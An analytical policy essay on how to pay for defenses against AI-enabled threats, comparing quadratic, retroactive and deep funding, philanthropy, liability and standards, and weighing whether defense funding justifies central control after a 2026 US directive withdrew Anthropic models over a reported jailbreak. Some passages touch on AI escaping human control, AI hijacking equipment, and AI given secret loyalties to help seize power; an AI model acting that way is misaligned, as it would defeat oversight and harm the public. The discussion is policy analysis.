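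The 1:50 figure is made up. According to the essay, the right way to combine such balances is an open question, and the problem might disappear if the walls didn't stop many people from crossing the border. The example shows that a defense can have this side effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect is common.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against ballistic missiles, partly because a country with good defenses might strike first without fearing retaliation. A vaccine that only one country had could likewise protect it from its own biological weapon. Repairs to open-source software carry much less of this risk because rivals can install them too. Governments can therefore avoid some of the danger by paying for defenses that other countries can also use.

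### Where money decides the outcome

Investment is most likely to decide the outcome when criminals attack ordinary organizations for profit. Effective protection already exists, much of it takes less than six months to install, and even partial protection makes some attacks unprofitable. Power grids and water systems with old equipment are harder to protect, because replacing the equipment can take longer than the buffer lasts. Spending on them has to begin early, and operators need ways to keep essential services running after a break-in.

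The outcome of a pandemic depends heavily on what people bought beforehand. A virus can spread around the world well before a vaccine is ready, even if the vaccine takes only eleven months. Stockpiled masks, air filters and working surveillance can slow the spread in the meantime. Factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would shorten the wait. These measures could decide the outcome if they can contain the virus, but nobody knows whether they could contain every virus someone might engineer.

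Investment in defense helps less when a weapon has no known countermeasure, or when two governments each fear that the other will strike first. In the first case, more research might eventually produce a countermeasure, but until then people have to prevent the attack itself. In the second, an agreement between the governments may protect them better than more defensive technology.

Toner's case for adaptation applies to people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. She also doubts that society would cope if very rapid progress created several new threats within a few years. Extra funding would then help less, because the same engineers, factories and officials would have to deal with all the threats at once.

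## Can defensive technology be funded without a central authority?

Step 3 of the back-door argument is that only central provision can make up the shortfall in shared defenses. That doesn't follow from the shortfall itself, because although someone has to pay for the defenses, it doesn't have to be a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that economists define a public good by certain abstract features, and that the definition has little to do with whether a government or a business supplies it.

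### Why d/acc needs public goods

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc program would speed up technologies that protect people from disease, hacking, physical attack and misinformation, without giving more power to an authority. Buterin links these aims in *d/acc*, arguing that free and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy, and that where it is hard, people fight until the strongest rule, or someone offers protection and then stays in charge permanently.

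He also thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that governments paid for virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that both sides of the AI debate had welcomed his program partly because he takes fear of a totalitarian world government as seriously as fear that AI will kill everyone.

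Decentralized defense is hard to make money from. A company that keeps its vaccine recipe secret can charge for the vaccine and decide who gets it. Buterin would like vaccines whose recipes anyone can inspect and use, but developers who give up that control also lose much of the income. His program therefore depends more on public goods funding than one that allowed patents and secrecy would.

Buterin accepts that people have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed central planning. He agrees that planners may abuse their power and that their plans tend to fit the present and then go out of date. He proposes dividing the money by a published rule that treats every project alike and takes many people's choices as its input, so that no official picks the winners. This is a good way to choose which projects to fund, but it doesn't settle who would provide the money.

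### Quadratic funding

Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, in which many small gifts attract a large subsidy. If donor *i* gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 yield (100 × 1)², or $10,000, while a single gift of $100 yields $100. In the first case, the donors provide $100 and a matching pool adds the other $9,900.

The formula corrects for free riding. When 100 people give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about $100. Someone who receives a hundredth of the total benefit therefore has as much reason to give as if they received all of it.

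In the earlier example, 100 firms would each lose $10 million if a shared system failed. They spent $2.3 million when they chose separately, although $6.9 million would have been best. With quadratic funding, each firm would give about $690 and the project would receive the full $6.9 million. The firms' gifts would add up to only $69,000, so the pool would have to supply the other 99 percent.

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, gets its subsidy pools from software foundations, charities and companies, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025). A pool usually holds $50,000 to $200,000, and Gitcoin scales the subsidies down to fit. Gitcoin reports that donors gave $36,657 in two of its rounds in October 2025, while the pools held $300,000. Each sponsor would be better off if another filled the pool, so quadratic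 funding moves the free-rider problem from the donors to the sponsors. A government could fill the pool from taxes, but then only the choice of what to fund would be decentralized, not the funding itself.

The formula also favors projects with many supporters. Suppose two projects share a $10,000 pool. Twenty companies each give $50 to a little-known security library, and 400 people each give $1 to a popular app. The app receives 89 percent of the pool, although its supporters gave $400 and the library's gave $1,000.

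That may be fair if all 400 people use the app. Miller and colleagues prove that the formula pays too much when donors also give for the sake of others, because it already counts each person's own benefit. They asked eight people who ran Gitcoin rounds what they liked and disliked about quadratic funding, and six said it tends to reward the most popular projects. One added that projects that promote themselves but don't deliver lose their support after a round or two.

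The researchers designed a new formula that raises the subsidy only when people from different groups support a project. By 2025, 32 of the 38 rounds held since its introduction had used it, alone or mixed with the old formula, to hand out about $4 million. All eight organizers thought it divided money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

Donors can also cheat. Suppose two people each have a project and $100, and each splits the money equally between the two projects. Each project receives (2√50)², or $200, so both people have doubled their money. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) works through this scheme and notes that it pays less when the pool is limited. Someone with several fake accounts could do the same alone, so organizers have to verify donors' identities.

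### Paying for what has already worked

Retroactive funding rewards projects after they have proved useful, on the theory that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Its largest trial is at Optimism, which runs a network for Ethereum transactions. Members of a small group of selected experts, called badgeholders, each have one vote on how to divide the money.

Optimism has struggled to find a good way to combine votes. It used a form of quadratic voting in its first round, averages in the second and medians in the next two. Suppose nine of ten voters would give a project 1 percent of the budget and the tenth, a friend of its developer, would give it everything. The average is 10.9 percent and the median is 1 percent. Using the median removes the friend's influence, but it also narrows the funding gap between good and excellent work. *Three Fundamental Problems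 in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that under median voting the top 1 percent of projects received only six times as much as the median project.

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) compared the voting rules on seven desirable properties, such as that more support for a project never reduces its share of the funding. The rule used in the third round had none of these properties. Buterin adds that a small jury makes a project's popularity matter less but personal ties to the jurors matter more.

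Optimism's first four rounds paid out over $100 million, and Briman and colleagues wrote that it had set aside another $1.3 billion. But the reserve consisted of Optimism's own digital tokens. Optimism has paused the program with 778 million of the 859 million tokens unspent, and forecasts no payments before May 2027, according to its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). It now concentrates its spending on winning business customers. Figures in Cointelegraph's *Optimism moves 546.9M OP from future airdrops to ecosystem growth fund* (2026) imply a price of about 9 cents per token in August, which would make the reserve worth roughly $73 million.

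The program's income was also precarious. According to Bankless, Optimism's public goods fund was getting 97 percent of its money from Base, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase's network, when Coinbase announced that Base would move to its own software.

Such pauses weaken the incentive for everyone. Suppose a tool costs $150,000 to build and has a one-in-five chance of earning a $1 million reward. The expected reward is $200,000, so the tool is worth building. If there is an even chance that the sponsor will have stopped paying by the time the reward is due, the expected reward falls to $100,000 and the tool is no longer worth building.

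Defense is also hard to reward after the fact. When an early warning succeeds, the only visible result may be an outbreak that stayed small, and jurors would have to guess how bad it might have been without the warning.

### Deep funding

Both methods tend to miss software that works in the background, such as OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Gitcoin's organizers concluded from the October 2025 round that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers".

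Buterin's latest proposal, deep funding, divides money according to how much projects contribute to one another. Jurors compare two programs and say which contributed more to a third, and by how much. They don't have to estimate what a program is worth to humanity, a question people answer badly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. If jurors decide that a web server owes 30 percent of its value to an encryption library, and that the library owes half of its own value to a mathematics package, then $100,000 for the server would be split into $70,000 for the server, $15,000 for the library, and $15,000 for the package.

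A large collection of software requires far too many such comparisons for a jury to make, since even 98 programs form 4,753 pairs. So anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all the values, and the jurors check a random sample. The models that best match the jurors' answers determine the payments.

Gitcoin tried a version with $350,000 and 98 programs. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that people used models to bet on how expert judges would value each program, and made money if their bets moved the market price toward the judges' scores. About 50 judges provided some 500 evaluations. The judges' opinion may override the market if the organizers suspect manipulation, so a small group of experts still has final authority. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, one organizer also reports incentive problems among the jurors.

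### The largest donor

dwddao and colleagues counted over $150 million distributed by Ethereum's funding mechanisms in about six years. That would pay for 15 months of the national sewage monitoring that microbiologists asked Congress to fund for 2027. Much of the money went to Ethereum's own software, so the total provides little evidence about whether such methods could pay for pandemic defenses.

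Buterin alone has given away far more. *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026), an advocate's survey of the field, puts the gifts from Buterin's two funds, Balvi and Kanro, at over $400 million, for projects including open-source biosecurity and cleaner indoor air. Most of the money behind d/acc's defenses against disease therefore seems to come from one donor, who decides what to support.

Philanthropy is voluntary, and a donor can act within days. It suits best-shot goods such as vaccine designs. But it depends on the donor's judgment and continued wealth, and it can displace public money. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* models a society that votes both on a tax for a public good and on whether to allow private gifts. In the model, allowing gifts can reduce the total supply of the good, presumably because voters choose a lower tax when they expect donors to help. A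 majority still always wants to allow gifts.

Investors are another private source of funding. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, launched a program for defensive startups in 2024 and takes an option to invest $250,000 in each. This kind of funding works for products with paying customers, such as security software, but it won't produce a free public warning about a new virus.

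### Order without a budget

The economist Eli Dourado argued in a 2024 talk, *The political economy of d/acc*, that economic history is full of private provision of public goods and that people who want to reduce AI risks without central control should study how it worked.

England's lighthouses are the usual example of a privately funded public good. Ronald Coase showed in 1974 that private owners had built and run many of them, paid for by fees from ships in port. But the owners depended on the state, because the Crown had granted them the right to collect those fees and ships couldn't refuse to pay.

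Dourado's own research offers a better case. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange traffic mostly under handshake agreements that either side can end at will. *Internet Security without Law* (Dourado, 2012) describes how they use this power against networks that shelter criminals. In 2008, a Washington Post reporter showed two internet providers evidence that a California company called McColo was hosting criminal gangs. Both providers cut McColo off without an order from any court or regulator, one of them within an hour. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost at once.

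The providers also built shared tools, including a telephone system that connects the engineers of any two networks directly. But a government agency, DARPA, paid for the first center to coordinate responses to computer attacks, after a worm spread across the early internet in 1988. The success against spam was also temporary. Google reported that volumes had returned to their old level by the following March, because the senders found other hosts.

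This kind of order works because each network needs connections to the others, and they can refuse to connect. The threat of being cut off doesn't deter someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model, because there is nothing left to withhold.

Companies can also sign contracts that bind them only if enough others sign. Suppose a $10 million security tool would save each of 100 firms $0.5 million, and each firm promises $100,000 on condition that all the others sign too. No firm risks paying for a tool that never gets built, and none can free ride, because the project needs every signature. But this also lets one stubborn or careless firm block it. If the contract requires only 80 signatures, at $125,000 each, the project can go ahead despite 20 refusals, but every firm then hopes to be one of the 20. Such contracts work best in small groups, or where large companies have enough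 at stake to pay even if others don't, as they did when they pledged money for OpenSSL.

### How far does Ostrom's work carry over?

Elinor Ostrom shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for showing that people who depend on a common resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation system, can often manage it themselves for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features of the arrangements that lasted:

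- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most of the people affected can help change the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties depend on how serious the offense is.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to organize.
- In large systems, local groups belong to wider ones.

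Researchers call a system with many independent decision-making centers "polycentric". Such a system may well include governments. Paying for a service and providing it are separate jobs, so a city can decide to monitor its sewage and pay for the monitoring while a university does the testing.

Internet providers have many of these features. Their engineers watch traffic, know whom to call, and can punish a careless network without going to court. A group of AI companies that exchanged warnings about attacks could have these features too.

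Local self-governance, like that of farmers sharing irrigation water, is poorly suited to engineered pandemics. A farmer who takes too much water mostly harms neighbors who can see the ditch, whereas a pathogen could come from almost anywhere and reach everyone. Penalties that match the offense and rules that improve with experience depend on violations being small and numerous, so they are of little use if the first serious one kills millions.

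In 2009 Ostrom applied her ideas to a global problem, arguing that cities, companies and households should cut carbon emissions without waiting for a worldwide treaty, though she didn't claim their efforts would be enough. Emission cuts are a total-effort good, so every ton helps even if other countries do nothing. Most cybersecurity research and disease monitoring are similar. Partial cooperation helps much less with a weakest-link good, because a customer turned away by 50 careful DNA companies can still buy from a less careful one.

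### Making the owners of hacked equipment pay

Buterin would like the law to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. The owner of a hijacked data center or laboratory would share the cost of the harm, which would give owners a reason to secure their equipment. Each owner could look for the cheapest protection that works, so no central authority would need to raise money or choose which defenses to fund.

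Liability would give server owners very uneven incentives to improve security. Suppose that every year there is a 1 percent chance that an AI hijacks 10,000 of the world's 10 million servers and does $1 billion of damage, which the owners split equally. The expected cost is $1 per server per year. A cloud company with a million servers should be willing to spend up to $1 million a year to remove that risk. A clinic with 20 servers would spend up to $20, and it might not even know about the law. Liability would affect the clinic mainly through others, such as an insurer that refused to cover unprotected equipment. Liability also can't make anyone pay more than they own, and Buterin admits that it wouldn't restrain armies.

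Dourado's paper gives reasons for caution about a proposal to make internet providers liable for malicious software that passes through their networks. He expects that providers would then have lawyers review information before sharing it, since it might be used in court. Legal standards would lag behind attackers, who redesigned their networks of hijacked computers in 2007 and made the old countermeasures less useful. Large providers might also refuse to connect with small ones to avoid being liable for the small providers' mistakes.

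Buterin's rule would apply only to catastrophes, so it would interfere less with everyday cooperation. But a company that noticed an intrusion might still keep quiet. A law could reduce this problem by lowering the damages for owners who promptly reported one.

### Comparing the ways to pay

Liability needs no central budget, but it needs a legislature and courts. The table compares it with purely voluntary methods and the usual tools of government.

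| Method | Scale | Speed | Who chooses the projects | Reach to late adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic and deep funding | Small so far | Weeks to months | Donors, or jurors and models | Poor |
| Retroactive funding | Over $100 million at Optimism, now paused | Pays only after the work | Jurors | Poor |
| Philanthropy | Over $400 million from Buterin's two funds | Fast | The donor | Only if the donor pays for installation |
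| Industry consortia | Large enough for shared software | Often slow until a disaster | Members | Mostly through products they already use |
| Liability | No budget needed | Slow to pass, then constant | Each owner | Good for large owners, weak for small ones |
| Public prizes | Tens of millions | Months to years | Officials set the goal, entrants choose the method | Poor |
| Taxes and procurement | Billions | Slow, but fast in an emergency | Officials | Good if the money covers installation |
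| Standards and mandates | Users bear most of the cost | Slow to pass, with a deadline afterward | Regulators | Best, with inspection |

Voluntary funding methods do worst at reaching late adopters. All of them can produce a free tool, but a clinic that ignores free tools won't use it.

Subsidies would persuade some clinics to buy protection, but they would also go to clinics that already buy it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 clinics already buy protection for $10,000 a year. If the government reimburses every clinic and the other 400 join, it spends $10 million a year to protect those 400, or $25,000 each. Under a minimum standard, the 400 clinics would pay the $4 million themselves, and the government would pay only for inspection. Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price (2017) find in a more general model that minimum standards are often more efficient than uniform subsidies when people value a public good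 differently. Some clinics might not be able to afford the standard, though, so a grant for the poorest would help.

Standards that name a particular technology may soon be out of date, a weakness Buterin also sees in central planning. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as installing urgent repairs within a week, and letting each organization choose the method.

### Where agreement is enough

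Companies could fund repairs to open-source software without being forced to. Hiring an engineer for every project in which Anthropic's search found flaws would cost about $102 million a year, which a hundred large companies could cover with about $1 million each. They have the money and would get much of the benefit. But they haven't been in the habit of paying before a disaster, so a government might reasonably step in if they keep waiting. Companies can also agree to share attack warnings, because they can exclude members that never contribute.

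Inventions that are best-shot goods need only one willing funder, such as a billionaire, a charity or a public agency. Having several helps, since each may back an idea the others rejected. Donors and charities could also pay for early work on verification devices, but governments would have to adopt them.

Defensive technology is hard to fund without taxes when it costs billions of dollars or needs continuous funding. Advance purchases of vaccines in a pandemic cost tens of billions of dollars, and private donors have not paid for vaccines on that scale. Sewage monitoring is much cheaper, but it has to continue between outbreaks, when donors lose interest.

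Legal requirements are most useful for weakest-link goods such as screening DNA orders, which nearly every company could afford to do. They would also apply to hospitals and water companies whose customers bear the harm from a break-in, and they can create demand for audits of AI developers, as the Illinois law probably will.

Defensive technology can be funded without a single world authority. National governments can tax and regulate within their borders, but no one can do so globally, and a DNA company that screens orders carelessly may be in a country that refuses to act. Other countries then have to rely on agreements they can enforce by withholding something, such as access to their markets. They can also pay for the reluctant country's screening, which may cost less than negotiating over who should pay.

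## Does paying for defense justify central control of AI?

Step 4 of the back-door argument is that the need to pay for defense justifies some centralization even if defense can win. It probably does justify central funding. Private donors are unlikely to pay for sewage monitoring every year or buy vaccines for a whole country, so national governments have to. But a shortage of money doesn't by itself justify central direction of research, central control of who may use powerful models, or exclusive control of AI development, each of which needs a further premise.

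Governments often pay for something without running the industry that makes it. The US government bought Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna without taking over either company. The National Institutes of Health spends most of its budget on grants to universities and hospitals, which hire their own researchers and can usually patent what they discover.

Central funding could still make control more likely in practice. A government that pays for defenses may want to choose who receives them, and the systems it builds to detect attacks may also let it watch its citizens. US policy in 2026 is a useful test case. The government announced a voluntary program to help defenders, and ten days later it forced a company to withdraw two AI models.

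### From paying to directing

Central direction is justified only if officials can choose the work better than researchers can, or at least if researchers left alone will duplicate work and leave gaps. Duplication is a problem in software security. If three companies scan the same open-source library with similar AI models and each finds the same 100 flaws, the library's volunteers will receive 300 reports unless someone compares the lists.

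The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is meant to prevent this. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws, confirms the ones that companies find and decides which repairs are most urgent. Companies take part voluntarily, so the clearinghouse doesn't command their work. The order's only step on funding is to have budget officials check whether existing grant programs have money to spare for AI tools that find flaws.

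A funder can also reward its allies and punish its critics, especially when recipients have few other sources of money. A laboratory that gets 90 percent of its income from one agency can hardly refuse that agency's demands. If it had ten equal funders, it could refuse any one of them and risk only 10 percent of its income.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a large customer can put on an AI company. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The company and the administration have since fought over the designation in federal court. Unlike Anthropic, a small laboratory that depended on one agency's grants probably couldn't afford a court fight.

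### Who counts as a defender?

Early access ties defense to central control more directly than funding does. Defenders benefit most from a powerful model if they get it before attackers do, so someone has to decide who the defenders are. In April, Anthropic made that choice itself when it picked the first members of Project Glasswing.

The June order gave the government a role in such choices. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. The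 Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, which argues for helping defenders first, treats the 30-day arrangement as the most important part of the order.

Whoever makes the list will leave out many people who need the model. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, so a list of a few hundred organizations can't include most of them. Some applicants are also hard to classify, such as a student who looks for flaws as a hobby or a company that sells both security advice and hacking tools. The government also has interests of its own, since the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones and may prefer that nobody repair certain flaws.

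This is a good argument for having some way to choose early users. Justifying general control of access also requires assuming that restrictions will keep the model from attackers for long enough to matter, and that the government will choose users better than developers or an independent body would. The first assumption is true only for a while, because open-weight models catch up within months. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

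### Three weeks in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with the same underlying abilities as the more restricted Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. On June 12, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to turn off both models for every customer to comply.

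The directive gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic says other public models could also find.

This is the company's account of a dispute in which it had a lot to lose, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But if the account is right, officials withdrew a model because it did what defenders use it to do every day. The ban on foreigners would also have hurt defense, because people around the world maintain the open-source software that Americans use. The lead developer of curl, for example, lives in Sweden.

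In late June, the government allowed more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It then relaxed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide by July 1. Anthropic promised to show future models to federal authorities before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another shutdown.

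OpenAI changed its plans without receiving any such directive. On June 26, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. It had to wait to release the model broadly until the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" in July.

### Licensing in practice

The June order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice without a law behind it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step created this system but that the steps together amount to one. The government now influences what standards a model must meet,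 who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight will probably treat a government request as an order.

The government finished its framework for reviewing AI models in August but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework. In the nonprofit's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without congressional oversight. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's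 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

Secrecy makes it easy to favor allies because outsiders might never find out. Conner gives the example of a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened. Conner, whose liberal think tank often criticizes the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

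"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and early July, when one company lost permission to sell its models and another waited for permission to release one widely. It is harder to judge how well the phrase fits later months, because the rules are secret. The government did not go on to take exclusive control. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the September 29 accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies accepted voluntary audits and board oversight under the accord.

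These events don't show that paying for defense leads to control. Alarm about what Mythos could do led to both the help for defenders and the restrictions. The government withdrew the models under export law, which existed long before the June order and doesn't depend on any defensive program, so it could have sent the directive even if it had never offered to help rural hospitals.

### Does weak defense invite control?

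Spending too little on defense may make central control of AI more tempting. Suppose that holding back a new model would cost its users $2 billion a month in lost benefits, while releasing it would lead to $5 billion a month in damage from attacks on poorly protected hospitals and utilities. Officials would have good reason to hold it back. If earlier spending on security had cut the expected damage to $1 billion a month, they would have good reason to release it, and the case for controlling access would disappear.

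Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a crackdown may be the only option for governments that haven't prepared for a dangerous capability. Intelligence agencies and the military would probably take charge because they have expertise that civilian agencies lack, but they also prefer secrecy and central control. Mythos was an easier case than an AI model that helped people make biological weapons would be, because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare than software repairs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the government to improve disease surveillance, DNA screening and its own model testing before the next alarm.

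They add that crackdowns can weaken defense. A developer that expects to lose its product may hesitate to tell the government that its next model has dangerous biological abilities. Officials would then lose time they could have spent preparing.

Some defensive spending does create tools for control, though. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the growth of FBI surveillance. Sewage testing could also be misused. A sample from a plant that serves 300,000 people shows almost nothing about any one of them, but the same equipment could show the police that someone in a single apartment building uses illegal drugs. A public health agency can avoid much of this danger by sampling only large plants, which is also the cheapest way to cover many people.

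### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unusual risks justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some products. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
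- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of the three marks it has. The table shows which marks each of several policies has.

| Policy | Acts before harm occurs | Restricts people who did no harm | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for finding and repairing flaws | Yes, but restricts nobody | No | No, if Congress approves the money |
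| Voluntary testing before release | Yes | Slightly, if it delays release | Partly, if it rests on an executive order |
| The directive of June 12 | Yes | Yes | Largely, since it used an existing law but no public process |
| Licensing under a new law | Yes | Yes | No |

Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing low on the scale and think it could help by giving defenders more time. They mainly object to trying to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone permanently. Even nuclear nonproliferation, which can rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, has required decades of diplomacy, an inspection agency and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no similar bottleneck, so a government that wanted the same result would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say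 in advance where they would stop.

One of their own examples suggests that escalation isn't inevitable. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Legislators had time to narrow the bill, which is a good reason to value the normal legislative process.

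Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, with many decision-makers strengthening their own parts of society. Schools and hospitals would get help finding flaws in their systems, companies that make DNA would screen orders better, and agencies would share warnings. If one hospital fails to prepare, the others are still protected. Restrictions on AI models, by contrast, depend on a single barrier, which could fail if one discovery made models much cheaper to train.

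Kapoor and Narayanan only "lean towards" fixing the normal process, and they admit that this would be hard for a government that is bad at such work. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and many groups could block or delay a decision. An executive order needs only one signature, and it places the burden on the companies that created the risk, which many people find satisfying.

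This is a serious weakness in their case, since the plan protects people only if someone carries it out. But central control also takes skill. Officials who can't coordinate a few agencies may also struggle to judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous, and a wrong judgment can cut off every user at once.

### One weapon that nobody can stop

The forum essay that proposes a joint American and Chinese monopoly on the most powerful AI rejects resilience as a general answer. Its author accepts that some fields, such as encryption, favor defense, but argues that distributed defense is safe only if all fields do, because one cheap weapon that nobody can stop would defeat it. A possible example is mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognize these microbes. Even if surveillance and DNA screening dealt with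 engineered viruses, attackers might turn to swarms of tiny armed drones or to something nobody has thought of yet. They could also start two pandemics at once for much less than it would cost everyone else to prepare for both.

The author concludes that a central authority must get the most advanced AI first and keep others from building weapons with it. Ordinary people could still use AI that the authority had checked, such as a medical system that could design new drugs but not pathogens.

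The author also doesn't think such a concentration of power would necessarily be terrible for everyone else. Advanced AI might make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could pay for everybody to live well. The other rulers couldn't easily remove them, because the generous ones would have the same weapons and could threaten to retaliate.

A simple calculation supports the essay's main point. Suppose there are ten kinds of extremely destructive attack, and each kind has an independent 90 percent chance of being stoppable. The chance that all ten are stoppable is only about 35 percent, and good defenses against nine would not be enough if the tenth could end civilization.

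This view differs from the back-door argument, which assumes that defense wins if someone pays for it. The essay holds that no amount of money will be enough to defend against some attacks. If that is true, the shortage of funding for defense hardly matters, and the case for monopoly depends only on the weapon. If it is false, the essay gives no reason why the need to fund defense would justify exclusive control.

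The monopoly also has to succeed every time. If it had a 98 percent chance each year of keeping rivals from building dangerous AI, it would have a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years. The essay's protection against bad rulers depends on several rulers each holding weapons that nobody can stop, so any one of them could cause the disaster that the monopoly was meant to prevent. Even a generous ruler could withdraw the payments, and the people who depended on them would have no way to vote that ruler out.

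### One Western project or several?

The case for exclusive control assumes that one project would be safer than several under good regulation. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively reject that assumption in Forethought's research note on a single Western project.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the results. Security could improve, since a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. However, it would also be a more valuable target.

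Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. When several companies build advanced AI, each has experts who can recognize misconduct at the others and a reason to expose it. A single project would have no such rivals, so it could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to a few people, who might use the AI to seize power. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public.

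Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. For example, regulation might fail to slow a race between companies, or only a single project might be able to protect its models from theft. They also say the danger of world-ending technologies spreading could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Anyone convinced by the argument about unstoppable weapons will probably think it does.

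Their advice doesn't depend on settling this, because they expect the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with several companies to adapt and sell. If there are several projects, a central body could require each to get its approval before training a much more capable model. Governments can also take a large part in AI development through contracts and partnerships, without merging projects.

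### Keeping funding separate from control

A government could pay for defense and still limit the power that comes with it. Several safeguards would help:

- Several agencies and charities fund the work, so a laboratory can refuse one funder's demands and survive.
- The agencies that hand out grants have no power to block AI models.
- Grant recipients release their tools and repairs to everyone, where doing so doesn't mainly help attackers.
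- The government publishes its rules for choosing early users, answers applications by a deadline and explains refusals.
- Health agencies collect no data on individuals from sewage and can't sample single buildings for the police.
- An order to withdraw a model states its reasons and expires after 30 days unless a court extends it.

The last of these resembles proposals from different sides of the June dispute. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

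American courts dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and that the court must decide promptly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Some evidence would have to stay secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a judge could examine it in private.

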